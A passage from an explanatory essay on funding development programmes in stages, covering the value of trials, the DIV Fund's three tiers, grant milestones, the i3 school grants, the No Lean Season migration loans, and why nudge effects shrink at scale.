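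A trial can also settle disagreements about the prior. Someone who thinks similar programmes do nothing on average would estimate the effect of reminders at 3.6 points and refuse to fund the programme at full scale. The planned trial is worth $0.58m to this sceptic, more than to the supporter, because it might show that a programme the sceptic would otherwise reject is worth funding. Both should therefore want the trial, even though they disagree about full-scale funding now.

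GiveWell does similar calculations for research on water chlorination. It assumes that it would fund chlorination for ten years if the programmes met its bar, and that the money would otherwise do ten times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. It calls both numbers guesses. The alternative use of the money can change the answer a lot. If the charity could gain $1m by spending its $4m on something else, reminders would have to add 5 points to be the better choice, and the trial would be worth about $0.7m because the two options would be almost equally good.

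### When to fund without testing first

A trial is worth almost nothing if no plausible result would change the decision. If full scale cost $1m instead of $4m, reminders would need to add only 1 point, and the same trial would be worth about $15,000. If full scale cost $10m, the trial would be worth about $2,000, because hardly any result would persuade the charity to go ahead. Research is worth most when the funder is close to indifferent and a lot of money is at stake, but people often want more of it on the programmes they feel strongly about.

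Delay can eliminate the rest of the trial's value. If the clinics can only run reminders for the next five years and the trial takes one of them, the charity's expected gain from testing first falls by a fifth, from $1.29m to $1.03m. The trial is then worth about $0.15m, less than its cost. If waiting destroys more than about 32% of the gain, the charity should fund the reminders now even if the trial is free. During an epidemic, a delay of a few months could destroy that much.

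A funder can sometimes start at full scale and test at the same time. Suppose the costs and benefits of reminders are spread evenly over four years and the charity can stop after any of them. In the first year it reaches nearly everyone, leaving a randomly chosen group without reminders for comparison. That year has an expected gain of $0.22m, and the option to continue for the other three is worth $0.96m, for a total of about $1.18m. Spending the first year on a small trial would leave only the $0.96m. But this assumes the charity would stop if the results were poor, which could be hard once it has hired staff and clinics and supporters have come to expect the reminders.

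The figures so far count only what the charity gains. If health ministries in other countries are considering reminders, they can use the result too. A trial that isn't worth $0.2m to the charity alone may be worth it to the charity and ministries together, in which case they should share the cost.

### The DIV Fund's three tiers

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), one of the best-documented examples of staged funding, began in 2010 inside the American aid agency USAID. The economist Michael Kremer co-founded it to pilot, test and scale new ways of helping poor people. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, counts 327 investments in 53 countries and more than 150 randomised trials over 14 years.

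DIV ended when the American government dismantled USAID, and its grantees lost funding they relied on. According to the DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026), the programme's former leaders raised $20m in an emergency round for those grantees and another $28m to spend over four years. They launched the DIV Fund as an independent non-profit on 6 February 2026 and later opened it to new applicants. Coefficient Giving is among its donors, and in May GiveWell and the DIV Fund (2026) announced a $5m commitment for water quality projects.

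The DIV Fund's *Request For Proposals* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Usual ceiling | What the applicant needs already | What the funder wants to know by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: piloting | $200,000 | A prototype ready for real use, and a good argument that it will help | Whether it works in practice and people use it, and whether it deserves a full test |
| Stage 2: testing | $500,000 | A successful pilot | Whether it improves people's lives compared with a credible counterfactual, at what cost, and who could pay for it at scale |
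| Stage 3: scaling | $1.5m | Causal evidence of impact, and a convincing case that it is cost-effective at scale | Whether it can run at scale with lasting funding |

The fund may pay up to $750,000 at Stage 2 in especially compelling cases. Applicants can enter at any stage if they meet the conditions of the earlier ones, even if someone else paid for the earlier work. A project that fails its pilot costs the fund at most $200,000 of the $2.2m it might have received over all three stages.

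The conditions differ for products that customers buy. The fund wants to see that sales can cover the full cost, but it doesn't require causal evidence, on the theory that people who pay for something probably value it. It does require such evidence if the buyer isn't the person who is supposed to benefit. For instance, a company selling a safety system to factory owners would have to show that the system reduces workers' injuries. For products that need both sales and subsidies, the fund applies a blend of the two sets of conditions.

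Under these rules, the PlayPump would have been a mixed case, since donors paid for the pump and advertising was supposed to pay for its upkeep. Before applying for Stage 3, its backers would have needed evidence that it was worth the donors' share of the cost. A comparison with a handpump could have supplied that evidence. Even then, $1.5m would have bought about 107 pumps at $14,000 each, compared with the 4,000 the promoters were aiming for.

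To choose among applicants, the fund estimates the social return on each grant from the benefit and cost per person, the number of people the project might reach, and how much the grant raises the chance of reaching them. In its example, a programme has annual benefits of $5 and costs of $3 per person, so it would create $200m of value a year if a government adopted it for 100 million people. A $200,000 pilot that raised the chance of adoption by 0.1 percentage points would therefore have an expected value of $200,000 for every year the programme ran.

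This is a sensible way to think about grants whose payoffs are rare and very large, but it is very vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Nobody can measure a tenth of a percentage point, and an applicant who writes 100 million people instead of 10 million multiplies the expected return by ten. The fund says it weights scaling potential heavily, so it will tend to pick projects with overestimated reach. Shrinking estimates of reach towards the average for past grantees would help, and DIV could calculate that average from its own records.

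### Results or activities

For each stage, a funder has to decide what triggers the next payment. This trigger is called a milestone, a checkable result due by a set date. It can be an activity, such as sending 200,000 reminders by 30 June, or an outcome, such as attendance at least 3.5 points higher than in the comparison group.

USAID usually paid DIV grantees a fixed sum for each milestone instead of reimbursing their expenses. USAID's *A Decade of Turning Bright Ideas into Global Solutions* (2021) lists the number of people reached and the amount of income generated as typical milestones. It illustrates the advantages with Living Goods, a charity that supports community health workers and received $5m in 2016 to expand in Kenya. Living Goods had planned to expand its own operations and help other charities copy them, but it learned that it would do better to help governments run the service.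 Because the payments depended on results, it could change course without renegotiating every activity.

Outcome milestones also transfer risk to the grantee. The reminder charity has a 32% chance of a trial result below 3.5 points, and if its salaries depend on that result, it may have to lay off staff because of bad luck. Large organisations can absorb such a loss, but small ones may refuse the grant or look for ways to influence the measurement. The funder could instead pay for activities during the trial, including reporting the result on time whatever it is, and use the outcome only to decide whether to fund the programme at full scale.

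People can game either kind of milestone. The charity could send 200,000 reminders to numbers it knows are out of date. If attendance is the share of booked appointments that patients keep, a clinic can raise it by not booking patients who often miss appointments, or by recording absences as cancellations. A randomised comparison group makes this harder, because staff would have to do it more in one group than in the other. The funder can also fix the list of patients on the day they are randomly assigned to groups and count all of them in the result.

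A grantee can easily reach a target headcount while the evaluation covers only some of those people. In *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024) reviewed a large American programme of staged grants for schools. Most grantees in its highest tier reached their target number of students, but about two thirds of them left a fairly large number of the participating schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without explaining why. The reasons may have been innocent, such as missing test scores, but a grantee could also leave people out to hide weak schools. A funder should therefore count towards the milestone only people whose outcomes are in the evaluation.

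### Who decides whether a condition has been met

As with forecasts, someone other than the grant's advocate or the grantee should judge the result. At USAID, specialists reviewed applications for DIV grants, then panels of staff and outside experts chose among them. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, lists peer review and staff input among DIV's early practices, but no investment memos and no internal advocate for each project. DIV partly modelled itself on venture capital firms, which often rely instead on a partner who champions the deal.

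The American schools programme required each grantee to hire an independent evaluator, and 94% of the evaluations met its test of independence. Grantees still chose and paid the evaluators, who might hope to be hired again. The government therefore had a separate team check each evaluation against published standards. A small funder can't afford a separate team, but it can choose the statistician itself and pay her directly.

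### Near misses and noisy early results

The charity's stopping rule, to stop if the trial finds less than 3.5 points, leaves out the option of repeating the trial before choosing between full scale and nothing. After the first trial, the standard deviation of the charity's belief falls to 1.44 points. If the revised estimate is then 4, a second trial of the same size is worth about $0.36m, but if it is 6, the second trial is worth only about $4,000. The funder can therefore write a rule that makes another stage depend on the result so far.

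If the second trial costs $0.2m, including the cost of delay, it is worth running only when the first one finds between about 2.9 and 4.1 points, which has roughly a one in seven chance. The charity would then stop if the first result was below 2.9, go to full scale if it was above 4.1, and otherwise repeat the trial once. It has to set this range beforehand, or it could call any disappointing result a near miss. It also has to combine both trials in its final estimate, because using only the better one would again select for luck.

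A funder who sets strict conditions early on will lose many good programmes. Suppose a funder pays for a larger trial only if the pilot's result is statistically significant. With a standard error of 4 points, the pilot would have to show an effect of at least 7.8 points. The funder would then drop 68% of programmes that truly add 6 points, although each would gain $2m at full scale.

By the charity's own numbers, the bar should be much lower. A $0.2m trial is worth paying for after any pilot result between about 2.9 and 12.3 points. Below that range the programme is too unlikely to succeed, and above it the charity should go straight to full scale. With a bar of 2.9, a programme that truly adds 6 points fails the pilot 22% of the time. About a quarter of worthless programmes pass, and each then gets a $0.2m trial, which stops most of them. So a pilot result of 3 points, though hardly distinguishable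 from zero, should usually lead to a better test. The same result from the larger trial would be close to the threshold for stopping the programme.

The Global Innovation Fund makes staged investments in innovations for poor countries. Its paper *Can RCTs inform scaling decisions* notes that early failure can teach a team something and lead to later success, but that the strength of investing in stages is the option to abandon projects with poor prospects. Some funders use that option. Britain's research agency ARIA, for example, cancelled the planned second phase of one of its programmes. A funder that never stops anything between stages bears the delays and paperwork of staged funding without gaining its main benefit.

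### Gaps between stages

A good programme can also fail because nobody pays for the next stage in time. USAID wrote in 2021 that companies can find early money relatively easily, but the amount they need next is too large for individual investors and too small for institutions. By then DIV had made 252 awards, and only one organisation, the solar power company ZOLA Electric, had won awards at all three tiers. The others that reached a large scale relied partly or wholly on money from other sources.

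The Center for Global Development recalls early criticism that DIV was too isolated within USAID and struggled to get its successes adopted. The agency's country offices had far more money than DIV, but no obligation to spend it on what DIV had tested. Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming scaling in innovation funders* (2026) concludes that innovation funders have made progress as catalysts but could do much more. Funders' staff wrote or helped to write the case studies it draws on, so the review is unlikely to have overstated the problem.

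The new DIV Fund's lower grant limits may widen the gap. It pays at most $1.5m at Stage 3, whereas USAID could pay up to $15m. The reminder charity could ask for a Stage 2 grant to run its trial, but if the trial succeeded, a Stage 3 grant would cover at most $1.5m of the $4m the charity needs. The fund asks Stage 2 applicants where the rest will come from and prefers those who already have an agreement, such as a health ministry's written statement that it intends to adopt the programme if the trial works.

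Shorter funding gaps can do damage too. The reminder trial ends on 31 August 2027, its result is due two months later, and then a committee has to meet. Until the committee decides, the charity will either keep its staff without funding or lose them and hire again. A funder can include a few months of salaries in each stage's budget and commit to deciding within, say, six weeks of the result. Grantees also need some protection if the funder fails, as DIV's grantees found when USAID closed. Having a third party hold the money for the rest of the current stage would provide that.

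### The record of the Investing in Innovation fund

The largest body of evidence on tiered grants with compulsory evaluations comes from the Investing in Innovation fund (i3), the American schools programme. Between 2010 and 2016 the US Department of Education made 172 i3 grants worth about $1.4bn, and 148 of them had completed evaluations in time for Goodson and colleagues' review. Development grants went to new ideas without prior evidence. Validation and Scale-up grants went to programmes that had already shown an effect somewhere, to test them on more students and in new places.

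| Tier | Grants made | Completed evaluations | Evaluations with positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 115 | 99 | 15 (15%) |
| Validation | 46 | 40 | 19 (48%) |
| Scale-up | 11 | 9 | 5 (56%) |

An evaluation counts as positive here if it found at least one statistically significant gain for students and no significant harm, after a correction for testing many outcomes.

Programmes with prior evidence succeeded about three times as often as new ideas. But about half of the programmes in the two higher tiers did not succeed again, even though the government had chosen them because they had worked before. A funder who read only the earlier studies would have expected most of them to work. Some of the earlier results may have been due to luck, or it may be harder to run a programme well in more schools.

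Some of the difference between the tiers comes from how the grants were evaluated. Nearly all of the 36 evaluations that failed the government's quality standards were for Development grants, and the failed evaluations were counted as not positive. More than two thirds of the Development evaluations met the standards, so the success rate even among those was below a quarter. Larger grants also paid for larger studies, which are more likely to detect a real effect. The Scale-up rate is based on nine evaluations, and one fewer success would have made it 44%, lower than the Validation rate.

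The results can't show whether staging itself worked, because nobody ran a similar fund without tiers for comparison. The tiers also mostly contain different programmes, and many of those in the upper tiers had built their evidence elsewhere. Among Development and Validation grantees that improved student outcomes, 38% (about 13 of 34) went on to win a grant in the next tier from i3 or its successor.

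Still, the tiers kept the cost of failure down. Development grants averaged about $3.4m, and grants in the two upper tiers about $18m. Giving every new idea an upper-tier grant would have cost the government an extra $1.7bn, mostly for programmes whose evaluations found no benefit. However, some of the 84 Development grants without a positive result may have funded good programmes whose studies were weak or small. Across i3, Goodson and colleagues found 12 large effects that were not statistically significant, eight positive and four negative, which suggests that some were real and others were noise.

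DIV's record shows a similar association. Kremer (2024), in *Economics and Innovation*, reports that 63% of the DIV innovations with an earlier randomised trial went on to reach more than a million people, against 12% of those without one. Nine of DIV's first 41 innovations reached that many people, so the percentages are consistent with five of eight and four of 33. Teams with better connections or stronger ideas may have been more likely both to get a trial and to expand. Reaching many people also doesn't show that an innovation helped them.

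### DIV's 17-to-1 return

DIV's supporters often cite an estimate that its early portfolio produced at least $17 of social benefit for every dollar spent. Kremer and three colleagues calculated it from DIV's first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine of these innovations reached more than a million people, and five of the nine had data good enough to value their effects. Those five were software for community health workers, cheap reading glasses, road safety stickers for minibuses, digital monitoring of staff attendance, and chlorine dispensers for drinking water.

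For each of the five, the researchers multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person. They credited DIV with a part of the total equal to its share of the money spent on developing the innovation. With future benefits discounted, the five came to $281m up to 2019. The researchers divided this by the cost of all 43 awards, including administration, which was $16m:

$281m ÷ $16m ≈ 17.6

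USAID's 2021 report also gives the benefits as $154m in one place, but that would make the ratio less than 10.

The estimate for the glasses shows how such a number is calculated. DIV gave $430,000 to test a way of selling them in India. A trial had found that glasses made tea pickers 22% more productive, and the researchers cautiously assumed 11%. Sellers distributed 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries. DIV had paid 5% of the development cost, so it was credited with 5% of the net benefit, or $31.8m. That implies a net benefit of about $94 for each pair, including pairs sold to people whose work is nothing like picking tea. For the stickers, which encouraged passengers to complain about dangerous driving, DIV paid 28% of the development cost and was credited with $2.6m.

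The method's great strength is that it counts the full cost of the failures. It treats the other 36 innovations as worth nothing, so the ratio is a lower bound as long as they did no net harm and the five estimates are sound. Kremer acknowledges in his slides that the method doesn't show what would have happened without DIV. DIV's contribution was close to zero if another funder would have paid for the glasses, and many times its 5% share if nobody else would have. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) uses a similar method and states that "there is no unique, correct way to allocate credit". The people who made the DIV estimate also had an interest in it. Kremer was DIV's scientific director, which he disclosed, and his co-author Sasha Gallant now runs the DIV Fund.

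In both portfolios, a few projects produced most of the measured value. The Global Innovation Fund estimated a return of 5 to 1 from five of its 38 early innovations, and one of them, a radio campaign on family planning, accounted for 59% of the claimed benefits. Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this to venture capital, where a few "superstar" investments pay for the rest. This is another reason to be lenient with pilots, because a fund may lose more by dropping one future superstar than it saves by stopping twenty weak projects. DIV's pilots reached about 8 people per dollar, the same as its Stage 2 grants.

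The 17-to-1 figure is weak evidence for staging because only two of the 41 innovations, the software for health workers and a project on report cards for voters, received a second award in that period. The only Stage 3 award, $7.4m of the $19.3m that DIV awarded, went to the chlorine dispensers.

### Whether the returns depend on the chlorine dispensers

When DIV agreed to pay for expanding the dispensers, Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on them, reported that 43% of households used the chlorine at scale. In the original trial, 50 to 61% of households had used it, compared with 6 to 14% in the comparison group. In 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7m for the dispensers. It later estimated that usage was lower than it had assumed, and its *Lookback* (2025) on the grant concludes that a smaller one could have tested the expansion.

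The 17-to-1 estimate, made in 2021, therefore includes a programme whose usage GiveWell has since revised down. If people were already using the dispensers less than reported in the years up to 2019, the estimate is too high. The glasses and stickers together account for $34m of the $281m, which leaves $247m for the dispensers, the software and the attendance monitoring. If the dispensers supplied half of that and their true benefit was 30% lower, the ratio would fall from 17.6 to about 15. If all three innovations were worth nothing, the glasses and stickers alone would still return about $2 for every dollar DIV spent. So the portfolio paid for itself however low dispenser usage was, provided the estimate for the glasses is roughly right.

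The newer figure is harder to check. The DIV Fund says in its launch statement and on its website that the return is $39 for every dollar. The website labels this an "updated estimate" and links to the analysis of the earlier, smaller set of grants, but neither page names the innovations behind the new number or explains the method, so readers can't tell whether it includes the dispensers, or at what rate of use. The estimate has risen from 5 to 1 in USAID's *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* to 17 to 1 and now 39 to 1. Some increase is natural, because benefits keep accumulating after the money is spent, and the researchers counted more kinds of benefit in the 17-to-1 estimate than in the first. A donor deciding how much to give the fund should use the 17-to-1 estimate, with the reservations above, until the fund publishes the list of innovations, the usage data and the share of credit it claims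 for each.

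## Testing against what would have happened anyway, first small and then at scale

Applicants for next-stage funding often present a before-and-after figure. For example, attendance might rise from 50% in March to 60% in April, the month reminders began. The DIV Fund asks its Stage 2 applicants for a test against a credible counterfactual because a rise like this can happen even when the programme has no effect.

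The charity may, for instance, have chosen these clinics because their attendance was poor, in which case it should expect a rise anyway. Suppose 100 clinics all have a true attendance rate of 50%, and each books 100 appointments a month. By chance alone, a clinic's monthly rate will have a standard deviation of 5 points. The ten clinics with the lowest rates in March will average about 41% that month and about 50% in April. That gain of nearly 9 points is almost as large as the one the pilot measured. This is called regression to the mean. It is the reverse of the optimizer's curse, because the charity picked clinics partly for bad luck that didn't carry over to the next month.

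Published studies also rely on before-and-after comparisons. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022, on the blog Data Colada) examines an experiment in a Swedish supermarket. Someone dressed as an employee told shoppers who were about to buy bananas that the organic ones cost no more than the others. The organic share of banana sales rose from 25% to 76%, but the 25% came from the previous week. The organic bananas could have been browner or more expensive that week, or different people could have been shopping.

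### Choosing the comparison group

A randomised trial of the reminders is easy to run, because a computer can pick the patients and the clinic registers record who came. But the charity must control who gets the programme and keep it from reaching everyone else. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* describes a trial of nutrition advice for mothers in western Kenya that was inconclusive because of contamination, which usually means the comparison group got some of the programme too.

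If the charity can't serve every clinic at once, it can draw lots for the order and compare the clinics that have started with those still waiting. A health ministry will find this phased rollout easier to accept because every clinic eventually gets the programme. It also suits changes that a clinic can't make for one patient and not the next, such as longer opening hours. But the comparison ends when the last clinic joins, so a phased rollout can't show whether a gain lasts. Patients may also put off appointments until their own clinic has the new hours, which makes the waiting clinics look worse than they would have without the programme. And a funder who promises the programme to every clinic gives up the option to stop, so whether later clinics join should depend on the results from the earlier ones.

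Random assignment does little to balance the groups when there are only a few units to assign. Uri and colleagues describe a trial in 12 schools that introduced a professional chef and more attractive displays of fruit and vegetables at different times. Afterwards, schools with both were 27 points ahead of schools with neither on the trial's measure for fruit. They had been 21.6 points ahead before the trial began, so their lead grew by only about 5 points.

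Sometimes an outside event decides who gets a programme, and researchers can use it as a natural experiment. If a ministry had paid for reminders only at clinics with more than 5,000 registered patients, researchers could compare clinics just above that threshold with clinics just below it. This costs little, tests the programme in ordinary conditions, and doesn't require researchers to withhold it from anyone. But it depends on the two sets of clinics being alike in every other way, which nobody can prove. For example, some clinics may have padded their registers to qualify.

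When a programme already reaches everyone it is meant for, a natural experiment may be the best available test. New programmes can be randomised more often than officials expect. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of the two American nudge units, which had run 165 tests since 2015. Only 13 of these were natural experiments.

### How many patients the trial needs

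With a baseline attendance of 50% and one appointment per patient, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n patients is:

standard error = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The pilot's standard error of 4 points corresponds to about 310 patients per group. The 1.8 points of the planned trial takes about 1,540.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the programme works as well as they hope. That requires a true effect of at least 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to reach the significance threshold and another 0.84 so that four trials in five exceed it. The planned trial therefore reliably detects only effects of about 5 points or more (2.8 × 1.8). If reminders add 4 points, the break-even effect, the trial has only a 60% chance of a significant result. To detect 4 points reliably, the charity needs a standard error of 4 ÷ 2.8 = 1.43, which requires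 about 2,450 patients per group.

The charity does better with 1,540 patients per group than with 2,450. Its stopping rule doesn't use statistical significance, and the larger trial, valued in the same way as the planned one, would be worth about $0.05m more to the charity but cost about $0.12m more. A health ministry that won't act without a significant result might prefer the larger trial, and could contribute to the cost.

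The charity needs more patients if it randomises whole clinics. Patients at the same clinic share its nurses, its queues and its bus route, so the twentieth patient from a clinic adds less information than the first. The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike they are. It is the share of the variation in attendance that lies between clinics and not among the patients of one clinic. With 20 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05, the charity has to multiply its numbers by:

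1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

| Effect the trial reliably detects | Standard error | Patients per group, randomised one by one | Patients per group, randomised by clinic | Clinics per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.8 | 1,540 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 4 points | 1.43 | 2,450 | 4,780 | 239 |

A correlation of only 0.05 nearly doubles the cost of the planned trial to $0.39m, which is almost all the trial is worth to the charity. Counting more patients at each clinic has limited benefit. With 100 patients per clinic, the charity would need about 9,200 per group, and it would need at least 77 clinics per group however many patients it counted at each. Analysts sometimes randomise clinics and then treat the patients as if each had been randomised separately. With 20 patients per clinic, this would make a programme with no effect look statistically significant about 16% of the time instead of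 5%.

So the charity should randomise patients if it can. Some patients will tell their neighbours about their reminders, but if this helps one comparison patient in ten as much as a reminder would, the trial will measure a true effect of 5 points as 4.5. That is a much smaller drawback than having to double the size of the trial.

### Why a pilot's effect can vanish at scale

A trial can measure a pilot's effect correctly and still predict the full programme's effect poorly. Charities tend to begin where they expect to succeed. A clinic manager who volunteers for a pilot probably keeps good phone records and has time for extra patients. During the pilot, someone from the charity may check every morning that the reminders went out, whereas at full scale one supervisor might cover fifty clinics. Reminders help people who forget their appointments but do little for people who can't afford the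 bus, who may be more common in the districts the programme reaches last.

A large programme can also affect people who aren't in it. Suppose a clinic can see 40 patients a day and books 80 because half of them don't come. If reminders bring in four more, the staff have to send four people home unseen, some of whom got no reminder. A trial that randomised patients within the clinic would show a gain for the reminded group, even though the clinic saw no more patients than before. Randomising whole clinics would show no gain, and this is the best reason to pay for the larger sample it requires.

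### No Lean Season

In northern Bangladesh, many landless families go short of work and food between September and the harvest. Some send a man to work elsewhere in the country for a few months, but others can't afford the journey. In 2008 researchers offered some of these households a loan or grant of about $9, enough for a bus ticket and a few days' food, if one member migrated. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), written by people working on the project, reports that the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. Daily intake rose by 550 to 700 calories per person, about a full meal. One and three years later, these households were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely than others to send someone.

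Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season. A 2014 trial varied the share of eligible households in each village that received an offer. Migration rose by 25 percentage points where 14% of these households received one, and by 40 points where 70% did, which suggested that the programme would work even better at scale. A 2013 trial, never published, had found no effect, perhaps because political violence and strikes that year discouraged travel. In November 2017 GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity and estimated that it did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

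By then the programme had grown almost tenfold in a year, from 16,268 households offered loans in 2016 to 158,155 in the 2017 season. A local microfinance organisation ran it from its branch offices, and for the first time the research team took no part in delivery.

The researchers tested the programme as it expanded by drawing lots to decide which branches would offer loans. Around each chosen branch, they picked a block of neighbouring villages for the loans and left out one village in the middle. If the new migrants were taking jobs from other people, migration from the omitted village should fall. The main comparison group came from branches that offered no loans. Surveyors interviewed 20 eligible households in each village they studied.

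*No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reported that the offer raised migration by 0.9 points, with a standard error of 3.6, and found no consistent effect on food or income. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) later put the effect on migration at 4 points, with a standard error of 5, in the two districts that had hosted the pilots. That result is compatible with a real gain of up to about 14 points, but not with the pilots' gains of 25 or 40.

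GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains how GiveWell revised its estimate of the programme's effect. GiveWell had started from the 2014 villages with the most offers, because they most resembled the full programme, and subtracted 20% as an educated guess. Those villages had the highest result in any of the three trials, so the discount was probably too small from the start. After the 2017 result, GiveWell expected 40% of the 2014 effect instead of 80%, which halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness. GiveWell removed No Lean Season from its top charities in late 2018, with Evidence Action's agreement. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme and ran a second trial at scale during the 2018 season.

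### Why the loans stopped working

The researchers came to favour an explanation based on the loan officers' targets. In 2017, 85% of the officers had a target for the number of loans to hand out, and most hit it almost exactly. The safest way to fill a quota is to lend to households that already plan to send someone, but those loans change very little. Evidence Action lifted the targets in 2018, and the effect in the two original districts rose from 4 points to 12, with a standard error of 4. That fits the explanation, but the standard errors are so large that the rise could easily be chance. The 12-point estimate also relies on a statistical adjustment, because 45% of households in the 2018 loan villages had migrated the year before, compared with 36% in the main comparison villages.

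Household surveys support this. Only about half of the eligible households in loan villages remembered being offered a loan in 2018, and those with a history of migrating remembered it most often. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that officers put about half as much effort into households that would migrate only with a loan as into borrowers who would have migrated anyway. The calculation uses memory of the offer as a measure of officers' effort and assumes that the mix of households was the same as in 2008.

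The programme's own records could not reveal the problem without data from comparison villages. In 2018, 41% of eligible households took a loan and then sent a migrant, against 42% in the 2008 pilot. If the loans raised migration by at most 12 percentage points, about seven in ten of those migrants would have migrated even without a loan.

Location also mattered. The 2018 offer had no measurable effect in the six districts that joined during the expansion, even though households there had similar incomes, schooling and migration histories to those in the original districts. A funder who had looked only at these characteristics would have had no reason to expect the difference. Combining old and new districts would have made the programme look ineffective in both years.

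The evidence for the other explanations was weaker. Severe floods hit the region in 2017, but households in unusually wet villages responded only about 3 points less to the offer, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2008 season was too dry to compare directly with the later ones. Families had become better off since 2008 and were eating nearly 25% more calories, but changes in household characteristics account for only about 4% of the drop. Evidence Action had relaxed the eligibility rules in 2017, though newly eligible households responded no differently from the rest. In the first analysis, migration appeared to have fallen by 4 to 7 points in villages near the loans. In the later one it had, if anything, risen slightly, so competition for jobs is an unlikely cause.

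Bryan and colleagues warned in 2018 that they had thought of all their explanations after seeing the result and had only weak evidence for them. The loan-officer theory has gained support since then, but that support comes from the same expansion that prompted the theory. A new trial that rewarded officers differently would be a much better test.

No Lean Season closed before anyone could run one. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* reports that in February 2019 the charity heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe the government agency that approved the programme. It ended the partnership and hired lawyers and forensic auditors, who went through thousands of emails. They could not corroborate any bribe, but the partner's cooperation was limited and Evidence Action's own staff gave contradictory accounts. Finding a new partner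 and rebuilding could have taken one to two years, and after the 2017 result Evidence Action decided its time was better spent elsewhere.

The allegations help explain why the programme ended in 2019, but not why the loans failed to raise migration in 2017. They concerned government approval, and Evidence Action learned of them months after the first results. If the partnership had survived, Evidence Action would have faced a harder decision after the 2018 trial, which found a moderate effect in two districts and none in the other six. Mitchell and colleagues found no measurable gain in earnings or food security in either year.

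### Published nudges and government nudges

Average effects in published trials can be far from results at scale. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials run by two nudge units. The published nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges raised it by 1.4. Behavioural scientists had greatly overestimated the units' results.

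DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the effects in published trials and those in the nudge units' trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The 2020 version of their paper attributed all of it to these causes. The typical published trial had 484 people in its treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. Its result had to be at least 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive result from such a trial is at least three times too large. Published papers whose best result just passed the significance threshold outnumbered those that just missed it by more than four to one. The units' trials had a median of about 10,000 people per treatment group, and DellaVigna and Linos had the results of all of them. Most of the remaining gap comes from the kind of nudge.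 For example, academics more often met people in person, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

If the reminder charity had based its prior on the published papers, with an average of 8.7 points and the same standard deviation of 3, it would have shrunk the pilot's 10 points only to 9.2. With the units' average of 1.4 as its prior mean, it would have arrived at 4.5, close to the 4.9 it actually uses. To detect a gain of 1.4 points reliably, it would need 20,000 patients per group.

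Several researchers have challenged the comparison. The banana experiment supplied the three largest effects among the published nudges, and without it the published average falls to 6.4 points. Uri and colleagues also found that the published set included a study by a researcher guilty of misconduct and counted the chef's 27 points as the effect of a nudge. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the largest 37 of their 74 published effects, accepted 6.4 as the revised figure, and noted that it is still far above 1.4. Uri and colleagues object to averaging studies of things as different as bananas, junk-mail stickers and carbon offsets for economists' flights. A funder can address this objection by basing its prior on the most similar programmes rather than on nudges in general.

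Selective publication may also explain less of the gap than DellaVigna and Linos thought. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, reanalysed 123 trials and found smaller effects where few people would have acted without a nudge, and where researchers counted the outcome more broadly. In their own trial of vaccine reminders in California, vaccinations at the health system that sent the reminders were up by 2.8 points after four weeks, but vaccinations anywhere in the state were up by only 1.0. After eight weeks the statewide gain was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. The reminders had mostly changed where and when people got a vaccine they would have had anyway. The clinic charity should therefore follow its patients for several months and count visits to other clinics.

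Even the 1.4 may be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, tested the units' trials for signs of selective reporting. The best-fitting models were those in which some results were missing, mainly ones where a nudge had backfired. Results can be missing even when every trial is on record, because a team can still choose which outcomes to report from each one. The evidence is suggestive, and Maier and colleagues don't accuse anyone of deliberately leaving results out.

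A separate dispute concerns a larger review of published nudges. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) concluded that no evidence of an average effect remained once they corrected for missing studies. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) reanalyses the same data with a method that also allows for researchers adjusting their analyses until a result becomes significant. It estimates an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations, about a third of the 0.53 it predicts for published studies. Nudges as a group probably have some effect, but a funder who takes the published average at face value will expect an effect about three times too large.

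### The cost and ethics of withholding a programme

If reminders work as well as the charity expects, the 1,540 patients in its comparison group will miss about 75 appointments that they would have kept with a reminder. The charity can partly make up for this by sending them reminders as soon as the trial ends. It can also exclude from the trial anyone for whom a missed visit would be dangerous, such as patients collecting tuberculosis drugs, and remind all of those patients. Following the comparison group costs very little because the registers already record who attended. No Lean Season, by contrast, had to survey its households three times a year, including families that were going hungry and received no loan.

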